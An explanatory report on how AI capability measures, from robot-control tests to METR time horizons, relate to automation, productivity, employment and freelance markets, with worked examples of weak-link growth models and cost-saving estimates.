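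The link between coding scores and robot ratings can be weak. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 points but the robot rating by only 70.

Playground believes AI companies are now training their models specifically to control robots, though it says its public results can't establish the cause. If so, much of the recent progress in robotics came from robot training rather than better general reasoning. Alternatively, the models may have gotten better at spatial reasoning, which coding tests hardly measure. Williams notes that roboticists became curious about GPT-6 Astra after seeing how well it built 3D models on a computer.

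A general cognitive ranking is still useful for choosing which models to consider. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch AI's general index, and they also took the first two places in the simulated humanoid test. But a buyer could not have predicted from the index how large Astra's lead would be, or that both models would fail completely at laundry. More thinking time doesn't reliably improve physical performance. In Berman and colleagues' tests, it made little difference to most Claude models, and Mythos Preview did worse than some older models at supervising MolmoAct on familiar tasks because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

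### What a success rate leaves out

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time may be very useful or almost useless, depending on how fast it works, how long it can run without help, where it can work and what it costs. The table compares some of the best-documented cases. All but the last come from Rivière and Denain, who relied partly on companies' own claims.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Unattended running | Variety of settings |
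| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's Vulcan, warehouse picking | Over 99% | Close to human | Asks for help in rare cases | Many kinds of object, fixed workspace |
| DYNA's robot, folding napkins | 99.4% | About 60% | 24 hours | Several locations |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | Over 95% | About a quarter | One-hour demonstration | One setting |
| Physical Intelligence's robot, folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth on simple items | No figure | New items in a new home |
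| Apollo 2, sorting brackets | 96% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Two factories |

If a robot takes *t* seconds per item and succeeds with probability *p*, the average time between failures is

$$T = \frac{t}{1-p}$$

At 30 seconds per item, a robot with a 96% success rate fails every 12.5 minutes on average. At 99% it fails every 50 minutes, and at 99.9% about once every 8 hours. One worker could look after a row of robots at 99.9%, but at 96% might spend much of the day walking between them. Robots need much less attention if they can deal with their own failures. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in its 24-hour run and must have got about five wrong, but nobody had to step in.

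A robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's 8-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower. Rivière and Denain say that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and that working 20 hours a day makes up for this. But at those speeds, a robot would do only about 2 to 6.7 hours of human work in 20 hours. Speed matters less in a home, where a robot can fold laundry while everyone is out.

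They consider adapting to new objects and places a bigger obstacle than speed. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. A robot in a factory may not need to adapt much, because the factory can keep its bins and brackets in the same place every day, but in a home people buy new pans and leave chairs in the way.

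The cost of a completed task depends on the price of an attempt and the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark of real robots, the leading language model succeeds about one time in ten. According to Playground, completing one of these tasks takes about $115 of computing and 30 minutes, which implies about $11.50 and 3 minutes per attempt.

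Simple tasks cost much less than complex ones. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that each run of Robocurve's test cost $0.94 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra's block and puzzle attempts cost the same, each block it put in the bowl cost about $1 and each puzzle it solved cost $9.40. A person paid $20 an hour who takes five seconds to move a block costs about 3 cents. On a harder test, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra chose and moved the right object in 90% of attempts, at about $5 per attempt, compared with 30% for a conventional control system.

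None of those figures includes the robot itself or anything it breaks. A client can delete a bad report and ask for another, but when a robot drops a plate, someone has to sweep up the pieces and the robot has to go around them until then.

### How long robotaxis took

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from an impressive demonstration to a service that works without supervision. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles, while they controlled the accelerator and brake. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In 2015, one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. The project became Waymo, which in 2020 opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

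That was 25 years after the cross-country trip and 5 years after the ride in Austin. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed by early 2026, though robotaxis still operate only in certain areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. In 1995, the car steered itself for 98% of the trip, and the researchers steered for the other 50 miles or so. A company can't sell driverless rides until the car can handle miles like those too.

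Driving is easier than manual work in one important way, because it doesn't involve handling objects. The software controls the car's steering and speed so that it avoids touching anything. A robotaxi can't do manual tasks such as lifting a passenger's suitcase out of the trunk.

Mistakes on the road can kill people, however, so a robotaxi has to be far more reliable than a robot that sorts brackets. A factory can start using a robot that needs help every 12 minutes if someone is already working nearby. Engineers in the 1990s and 2000s also had nothing like today's pretrained models. The 25-year wait for robotaxis is therefore a poor guide to how long any other robot will take, but other robots may well follow a similar path, with supervised trials in a few chosen places before wider use. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*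 (2026), the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if the trials go well.

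## From automated tasks to economic output

Robots can still do only a small part of manual work, while AI is taking over more of the work people do on computers. How much an economy gains from this uneven progress depends on how much it needs both kinds of work at once.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed all seven people on board. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal. In this theory, one badly done step can ruin the value of all the others. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, uses the accident to explain why economists call such steps weak links.

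The blog also quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But nobody who uses one is 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a grid of numbers. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

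In the 1960s, William Baumol described how uneven productivity growth affects an economy. A string quartet still needs four players and as much time to perform a piece as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the products of fast-improving sectors get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the slow-improving sectors, which increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

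Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, and the tasks left to people limit total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds machines that keep improving at the tasks they have taken over.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces output *Y* from cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, both starting at 1. It spends 40% of its income on cognitive work and 60% on physical work. These shares are illustrative, though 40% isn't far from the 46% of US wages that Dingel and Neiman found in jobs people could do from home.

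The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At zero, the economy needs them in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a cake. A common formula for output is

$$Y = \left(0.4\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.6\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes

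$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.4}{C} + \dfrac{0.6}{P}}$$

If AI multiplies cognitive work by ten and physical work stays the same, output is 1/(0.04 + 0.6), or 1.56 times what it was. With unlimited cognitive work, the first term disappears and output reaches 1/0.6, or 1.67 times what it was. Going from ten times as much cognitive work to an unlimited amount therefore adds less than 7% to output.

Doubling physical work would raise output much more. With ten times the cognitive work and twice the physical work, output is 1/(0.04 + 0.3), or 2.94. In an economy that already has plenty of AI for office work, a robot that doubles what roofers and nurses can do would therefore add far more to output than a better language model.

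Spending shifts the way Baumol described. After the tenfold increase, cognitive work is so cheap that the economy spends 6% of its income on it, down from 40%, and the other 94% on physical work.

The ceiling of 1.67 assumes that displaced cognitive workers do no other work. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as existing physical workers, the amount of physical work done would rise by a factor of 1/0.6, and output would reach 2.78. If only half of them moved, output would reach 2.22. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, and the new electrician also needs tools and a van, so 2.78 is a long-run upper limit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this delay by having displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations.

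The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Ten times the cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited, and all freed workers do physical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 0.75 | 2.06 | 4.63 | 7.72 |
| 1 | 2.51 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *C*^0.4 × *P*^0.6. Ten times the cognitive work then gives 2.51 times the output, and output keeps rising as long as cognitive work does. The elasticity matters much less for a tenfold increase in cognitive work, which multiplies output by between 1.24 and 2.51, than for an unlimited increase.

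### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They note that most studies of how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) replaces labour find elasticities below 1. One literature review gives an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the studies also count the labour that firms replace by automating more tasks.

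They also look at computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income spent on it would have risen as computing got cheaper. The share paid to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period. In the worked example, the share spent on cognitive work also falls as its quantity rises.

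Neither kind of evidence directly measures how well cognitive work replaces physical work. Some substitution clearly happens, since a good diagnosis can make an exploratory operation unnecessary and careful planning can spare a plumber a second visit. Firms may substitute more once they have time to redesign their products, for example by choosing parts that need less assembly. But planning can't reduce the plumber's visits below one. An elasticity estimated from small changes may be badly wrong for a change as large as making cognitive work unlimited.

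*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' expectations to how seriously economists take weak links. The table supports this, since two people who agree completely about what AI will be able to do can still reach estimates of output that differ several-fold.

### Estimates for remote work

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work that a remote worker could do, with unlimited productivity. They assume that this work receives a third of GDP, or half of what labour receives. The general formula for the ceiling, where *s* is the share of income paid for the automated work, is

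$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With *s* at one third and an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 20%. At 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. Unlimited productivity in software alone, which is about 2% of GDP, would add only about 2% to GDP at an elasticity of 0.5. These are one-off increases in the level of output, and they don't account for workers moving to other tasks.

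In 2025, Epoch AI published a much larger estimate for automating remote work. The economy doubles in the most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the author considered more likely. The author's main reason is that remote and non-remote work probably substitute for each other quite easily.

In the worked example, output can at most double when the elasticity is about 0.58 and can at most rise tenfold when it is about 0.82. Available evidence can't rule out either value for these two kinds of work. Even at 0.82, a hundred times as much cognitive work would multiply output by only 3.8, and approaching the tenfold limit would take vastly more. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario therefore applies to the very long run or to AI labour that costs almost nothing.

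### The last few tasks

In weak-link models, whether growth is slow depends on whether people remain essential to any task. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the rest, which might include rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)), which is 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution *σ* is 0.3 and 20 when it is 0.5. Afterwards, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%.

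If machines can do every task, including research, growth keeps accelerating. Restrepo (2025) examines a version of this case in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth depends on it and "supplementary" otherwise. In his model, all bottleneck work is automated, and output then grows with the supply of computing power. People may still do some supplementary work, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

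A cognitive AI could help automate the physical weak links by designing better robots. Jones and Tonetti include this kind of feedback, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In their simulations, growth accelerates very slowly if machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth explodes if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry and every task can eventually be automated.

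Their historical estimates are less secure than the model's logic because they rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for data on what share of tasks each industry had automated and when. On those figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the private business sector. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no further tasks had been automated, but this estimate assumes an elasticity of 0.3, so it isn't independent evidence that the elasticity is low.

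### Adding up cost savings

A simpler method avoids choosing an elasticity. It multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the proportion of those costs it saves:

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share of costs affected} \times \text{saving}$$

If AI affects 20% of costs and saves a quarter of them, productivity rises by about 5%. Multiplying the two figures this way follows from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, and it is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, if cognitive work becomes 10% more productive, the method predicts that output rises by 0.4 × 10%, or 4%, close to the exact answer of 3.8%. For the tenfold increase, which is a 900% productivity gain, it predicts 360%, but the exact answer is 56%.

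The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.66% over ten years. Merali used the same framework with his trial results and got about 20%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 100% |
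| Effect on labour productivity or cost | 27% | 175% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Product | 0.70% | 19.9% |

The inputs are the ones Merali quotes, except for the 23%, which Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Acemoglu's published figure of 0.66% corresponds to a slightly lower labour share, about 0.53.

The whole difference comes from two assumptions, the productivity figure and the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Replacing only Acemoglu's productivity figure of 27% with Merali's would give 4.6%, and raising only the share worth automating from Acemoglu's 23% to 100% would give 3.1%.

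Acemoglu's 27% is an average from early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. It excludes any improvement in models over the following decade, which already looks like a serious omission. The 23% is also weak evidence about language models, because automating a visual inspection may require cameras and a custom system for one bakery, whereas a firm can start using a chatbot almost immediately.

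Merali starts with the 81% gain in base earnings per minute from his trial and assumes that better models will keep cutting task times by 8% a year. After five years, a worker with AI would be 175% more productive than one without, and he uses that figure, from the midpoint of the decade, to represent the whole decade. He also assumes that running the models will cost very little compared with wages.

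However, a productivity gain of 175% cuts costs by only 64%, because someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% as long for the same task. Using 64% instead of 175% in the sum gives about 7%. The labour in question makes up only 19.9% × 0.57, or 11.3%, of all costs, so the saving couldn't reach 20% even if AI did that work for free. Output can grow by more than the saving if people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, but with an elasticity of 1, Merali's inputs still imply only about 12%.

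Other choices could raise the figure. Merali notes that his calculation leaves out any speed-up in research and development, and that the share of exposed tasks comes from a study done in 2023, when agents could do much less. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu's own estimate is less than 0.1 points a year.

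### National statistics in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve American statistics for signs of "transformation", the lab's term for explosive growth driven by AI. As of May, seven of the twelve showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence, and two showed strong evidence.

Total factor productivity, one of the seven indicators, shows no break from its recent growth. The share of national income that goes to owners of capital counts as strong evidence because it keeps rising, as it would if machines were replacing workers. But it has been rising for a long time, so AI can't be the whole reason. Computers and related equipment make up a growing share of business equipment, which is mild evidence, though that share has only returned to its level of the early 2000s.

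AI could be adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, far short of explosive growth, without moving most of these indicators.

The lab also tracks employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of the extent to which AI could do or speed up their tasks. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed group and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, for a total fall of about 12% and a total rise of about 7% by April 2026.

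Workers of that age held only 7.4% of the jobs at these firms in 2022, so a large change for them barely shows in the total. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The lab cites a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no difference between firms that encouraged staff to use AI and those that didn't. Another study attributes the drop in junior hiring to how easily people can do the jobs remotely. But a study of résumés and job advertisements found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that hadn't.

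One of the lab's own results does suggest that AI contributes to weaker employment among young workers. The lab used usage data from Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly delegate whole tasks from those in which they mostly work with the AI. Young workers' employment was weaker where delegation was common, but it had no clear relationship with collaborative use.

Surveys of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia show that AI adoption is widespread and highest among American firms. Firms expect to use more AI within three years in every application except text generation. The gap between current and expected use is relatively large for robots and autonomous vehicles.

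### Freelance markets

Freelance platforms may show the effects of AI earlier than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. They also sell the kind of work that the Remote Labor Index tests. The literature review in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes a study in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or rose.

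Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each freelancer's hourly rate and profile information, such as education, ratings and past work, to predict how many contracts the freelancer would get. They measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in kinds of work more and less exposed to AI.

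In the most exposed categories, the importance of signals of a freelancer's skill fell by about 7.8% compared with an unexposed category, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients may be treating exposed work more like a commodity, for which one supplier is about as good as another. Total demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

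The data come from profiles still visible in March 2026. Freelancers who closed their accounts aren't included, so the study may miss some of those who lost the most work. Except for ratings and contract histories, the profiles show what freelancers wrote in 2026, not what clients saw in 2022.

Small jobs seem to have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The whole market fell by 19.1%, so the loss of entry-level work cannot be the only change. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%.

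Upwork (2026) also surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. More competition for fewer jobs could by itself make clients more sensitive to price, though not obviously more so in exposed categories.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

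Clients therefore seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying much higher hourly rates. The study can't show that AI caused this, because clients who ask for AI may have planned larger projects anyway. It also doesn't show whether the larger AI projects make up for the small jobs that have disappeared.

Data from these markets don't measure output. When a shop owner uses a chatbot to translate a menu, a translator loses a contract, but the shop still gets its menu. There is strong evidence that AI has changed who gets hired and for what, but much weaker evidence that it has made the economy larger.

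### Bottlenecks

If bottlenecks explain the modest effect so far, large gains on single tasks should lead to smaller gains for the whole firm. Chen and Stratton found this pattern in software, where slower reviews seem to have held up the extra code from agents. The fall in computers' share of income is also consistent with bottlenecks.

The code review bottleneck is cognitive, though, unlike the physical one in the worked example, so better AI reviewers could remove it without robots. Firms can also hire more reviewers or change which code gets a full review, which would make the bottleneck temporary.

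The physical bottleneck probably hasn't had much effect yet. An economy reaches it when cognitive work has become plentiful, and in February 2026 the best agent could still do only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index projects to a client's standard. In the worked example, a 10% increase in cognitive work raises output by about 3.8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 3.9% at an elasticity of 1. So weak links can't explain why a small increase in cognitive work has a small effect, though they would matter after a large increase.

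### Slow adoption and the J-curve

Delay is a better explanation for 2026. The April and May statistics cover an economy that mostly used AI systems older than those leading today's benchmarks. Many workers also use AI only lightly. One in five American workers told Epoch AI that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. If each of those workers saved two hours of a 40-hour week, total working time would fall by 1%. Spread over two years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

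Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they no longer needed one central shaft to drive every machine. But they had to rearrange the building to take advantage of this, as the blog survival8 (2026) recounts, and such changes took decades.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It then spends a year preparing to use AI, with five employees working on new procedures and training instead of serving customers. Sales fall to $9.5 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The new procedures are valuable, but the statistics don't count them as output. If sales then rise to $11 million, measured productivity rises by 16% in a year, even though part of that gain came from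 the earlier investment. On a chart, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

Jones and Tonetti identify another reason for delay. A firm has a reason to automate a task as soon as a machine costs slightly less than a person, but the saving is close to zero at first and grows only as the machine gets cheaper or better. The price of AI is falling much faster than the price of electric motors did, so the delay could be shorter.

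Some data support the idea of a delay. Siddiq and Zhang found that the effects on freelancers grew over time and were largest at the end of their study, in early 2026. But the J-curve is hard to test while productivity is flat, because a firm investing wisely in AI and a firm wasting money on it both show higher costs and no extra output. Workplace adoption also may not rise steadily, since some recent surveys in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection show it falling.

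If the gains from AI are delayed because firms need time to reorganise, early adopters should pull ahead after a few years, even with the tools they already have. If a bottleneck is holding back the gains, they will not pull ahead until they automate the slow step or put more people on it. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, too soon after the spread of coding agents to tell which explanation is right.

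### Poor measurement

Official statistics miss part of what AI has added to the economy. Epoch AI estimates that they understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, which is a lot for an economy that grows by about 2% a year. It says this is because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. That income is hard to trace because Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them.

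However, Nvidia earns this income by selling equipment for AI. The income is weak evidence of whether an accountant or a nurse gets more done with AI, which work benchmarks are supposed to help predict. Counting all of it would make the economy look larger even if none of Nvidia's customers became more productive.

Economic statistics can also miss benefits to users. When a family uses a chatbot to translate a grandparent's letters instead of paying a translator $200, GDP may fall by nearly $200 until the family spends the money on something else. The family is better off, but the statistics show a smaller translation industry. Free and very cheap services were causing this problem long before chatbots, so it can hide a new productivity boom only if the unmeasured benefits have recently become much larger.

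Poor measurement of economic output doesn't explain the employment figures, because payroll data are counts of people, not estimates of the value they produce. It also can't explain Chen and Stratton's result, which is based on completed software tasks rather than prices or GDP.

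## What automation forecasts can infer from test scores

National statistics show only small effects from AI so far, so claims about its effect on jobs by 2030 are forecasts. Some forecasters rate occupations by how much of the work a machine could do. Others extend a trend in test results to a level they think matters. Both methods estimate what AI can do, and predicting job losses from those estimates requires several more assumptions.

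### Rating occupations

The best-known occupational forecast is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each one by hand as automatable or not. They then chose nine O\*NET variables that they thought held automation back. Three were physical (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions), and the other six covered creativity and social skills such as negotiation. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from these variables, then used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

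Frey and Osborne thought those jobs might become automatable within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, American unemployment was 4.2% in June, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). They were estimating what would be technically possible, not how many jobs employers would cut, so the unemployment rate doesn't refute them. Their ranking of occupations is a fairer test, and it has held up badly. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation and software developers about 4%, but AI agents now write a great deal of code, while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

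They also gave each occupation a single probability of automation, although two people with the same job title may do quite different work. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise with survey data on the tasks individual workers said they did, and estimated that 9% of US jobs were automatable. Their estimate was lower because most workers in "automatable" occupations spent part of their time on something hard to automate, such as dealing with customers.

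In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published the standard estimate of how much work is exposed to language models. People and GPT-4 rated each O\*NET task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks that would need extra software built around the model got a separate rating. About 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Acemoglu and Merali both took their 19.9% share of exposed tasks from this study.

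Eloundou and her co-authors gave no date and didn't predict job losses, so their result can't turn out wrong in the way that Frey and Osborne's can. Much of the extra software now exists as agents, but people don't use AI for all the tasks it could speed up. 新智元 reports an analysis by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who found no O\*NET occupation in which Claude systematically does every task. Each occupation includes something that AI can't do yet, such as meeting people in person or moving objects.

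### Exposure measured by use

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people do with Claude instead of ratings. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index that Anthropic publishes from those records, and they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, highly exposed occupations had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, but they found no effect on employment. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

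In contrast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, and that firms had adjusted mainly through employment, not pay. The result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. A fall among workers in their early twenties could easily be missed in an average over all ages, which may explain why Edlich and Slok found no change in employment, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about pay.

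Edlich and Slok's wage result is also odd because the decline was 24.3% among service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. One might expect the reverse from a product that programmers use so heavily. Some of the drop could be due to the end of the unusually large raises that low-paid Americans got after the pandemic. Measuring use is still better than measuring potential use, but it can't show by itself that AI changed wages.

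### METR's time horizon

Most trend forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also shows a stricter version that requires 80% success. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in minutes, because the hours refer to human working time.

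The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 would multiply time horizons by ten each year. If it continued, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would have a successor that could do a working year's task, about 2,000 hours, half the time after

$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{2000}{27} \approx 22 \text{ months}$$

That would be about September 2028. Forecasters who relied on this trend have, if anything, been too cautious. In February, Epoch AI's Anson Ho expected AI to manage tasks about one day long by the end of 2026. METR's measurement of 27 hours is more than three working days, though it used newer tasks.

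Errors in the human completion times have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about four months.

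The content of the tasks is a bigger problem. METR (2026) acknowledges that they are largely software tasks with answers that a program can check, and that most of those behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. Ho reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, although they grew at about the same rate. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. On freelance projects of many kinds, longer jobs weren't harder for AI.

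METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's time horizon graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

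### Time horizons on a company's own work

AI companies have begun to publish results from work their staff actually give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research, and Udinmwen (2026) summarises the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Since agents succeeded at just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on this work is probably a few hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

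The difference is much larger at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured for comparable models, and 41 times longer than Google's. His figures imply that agents reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

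Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. Its long horizons are reconstructed from Epoch AI's general capability index, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon also depends heavily on how many of the tasks were possible. If staff sometimes ask an agent for something that can't be done as described, which is common in research, even a perfect agent might never reach 80%.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the forecasts by only about 18 months, the time five doublings take at METR's current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's measured horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, extrapolating from benchmarks will give dates that are too early by a growing margin. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, so the next few updates from OpenAI and Google will be more informative than another point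 on METR's graph.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up enormously. Its forecasts show that a lot can depend on how test scores are used to predict real-world events. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

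Some of that change came from data showing that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

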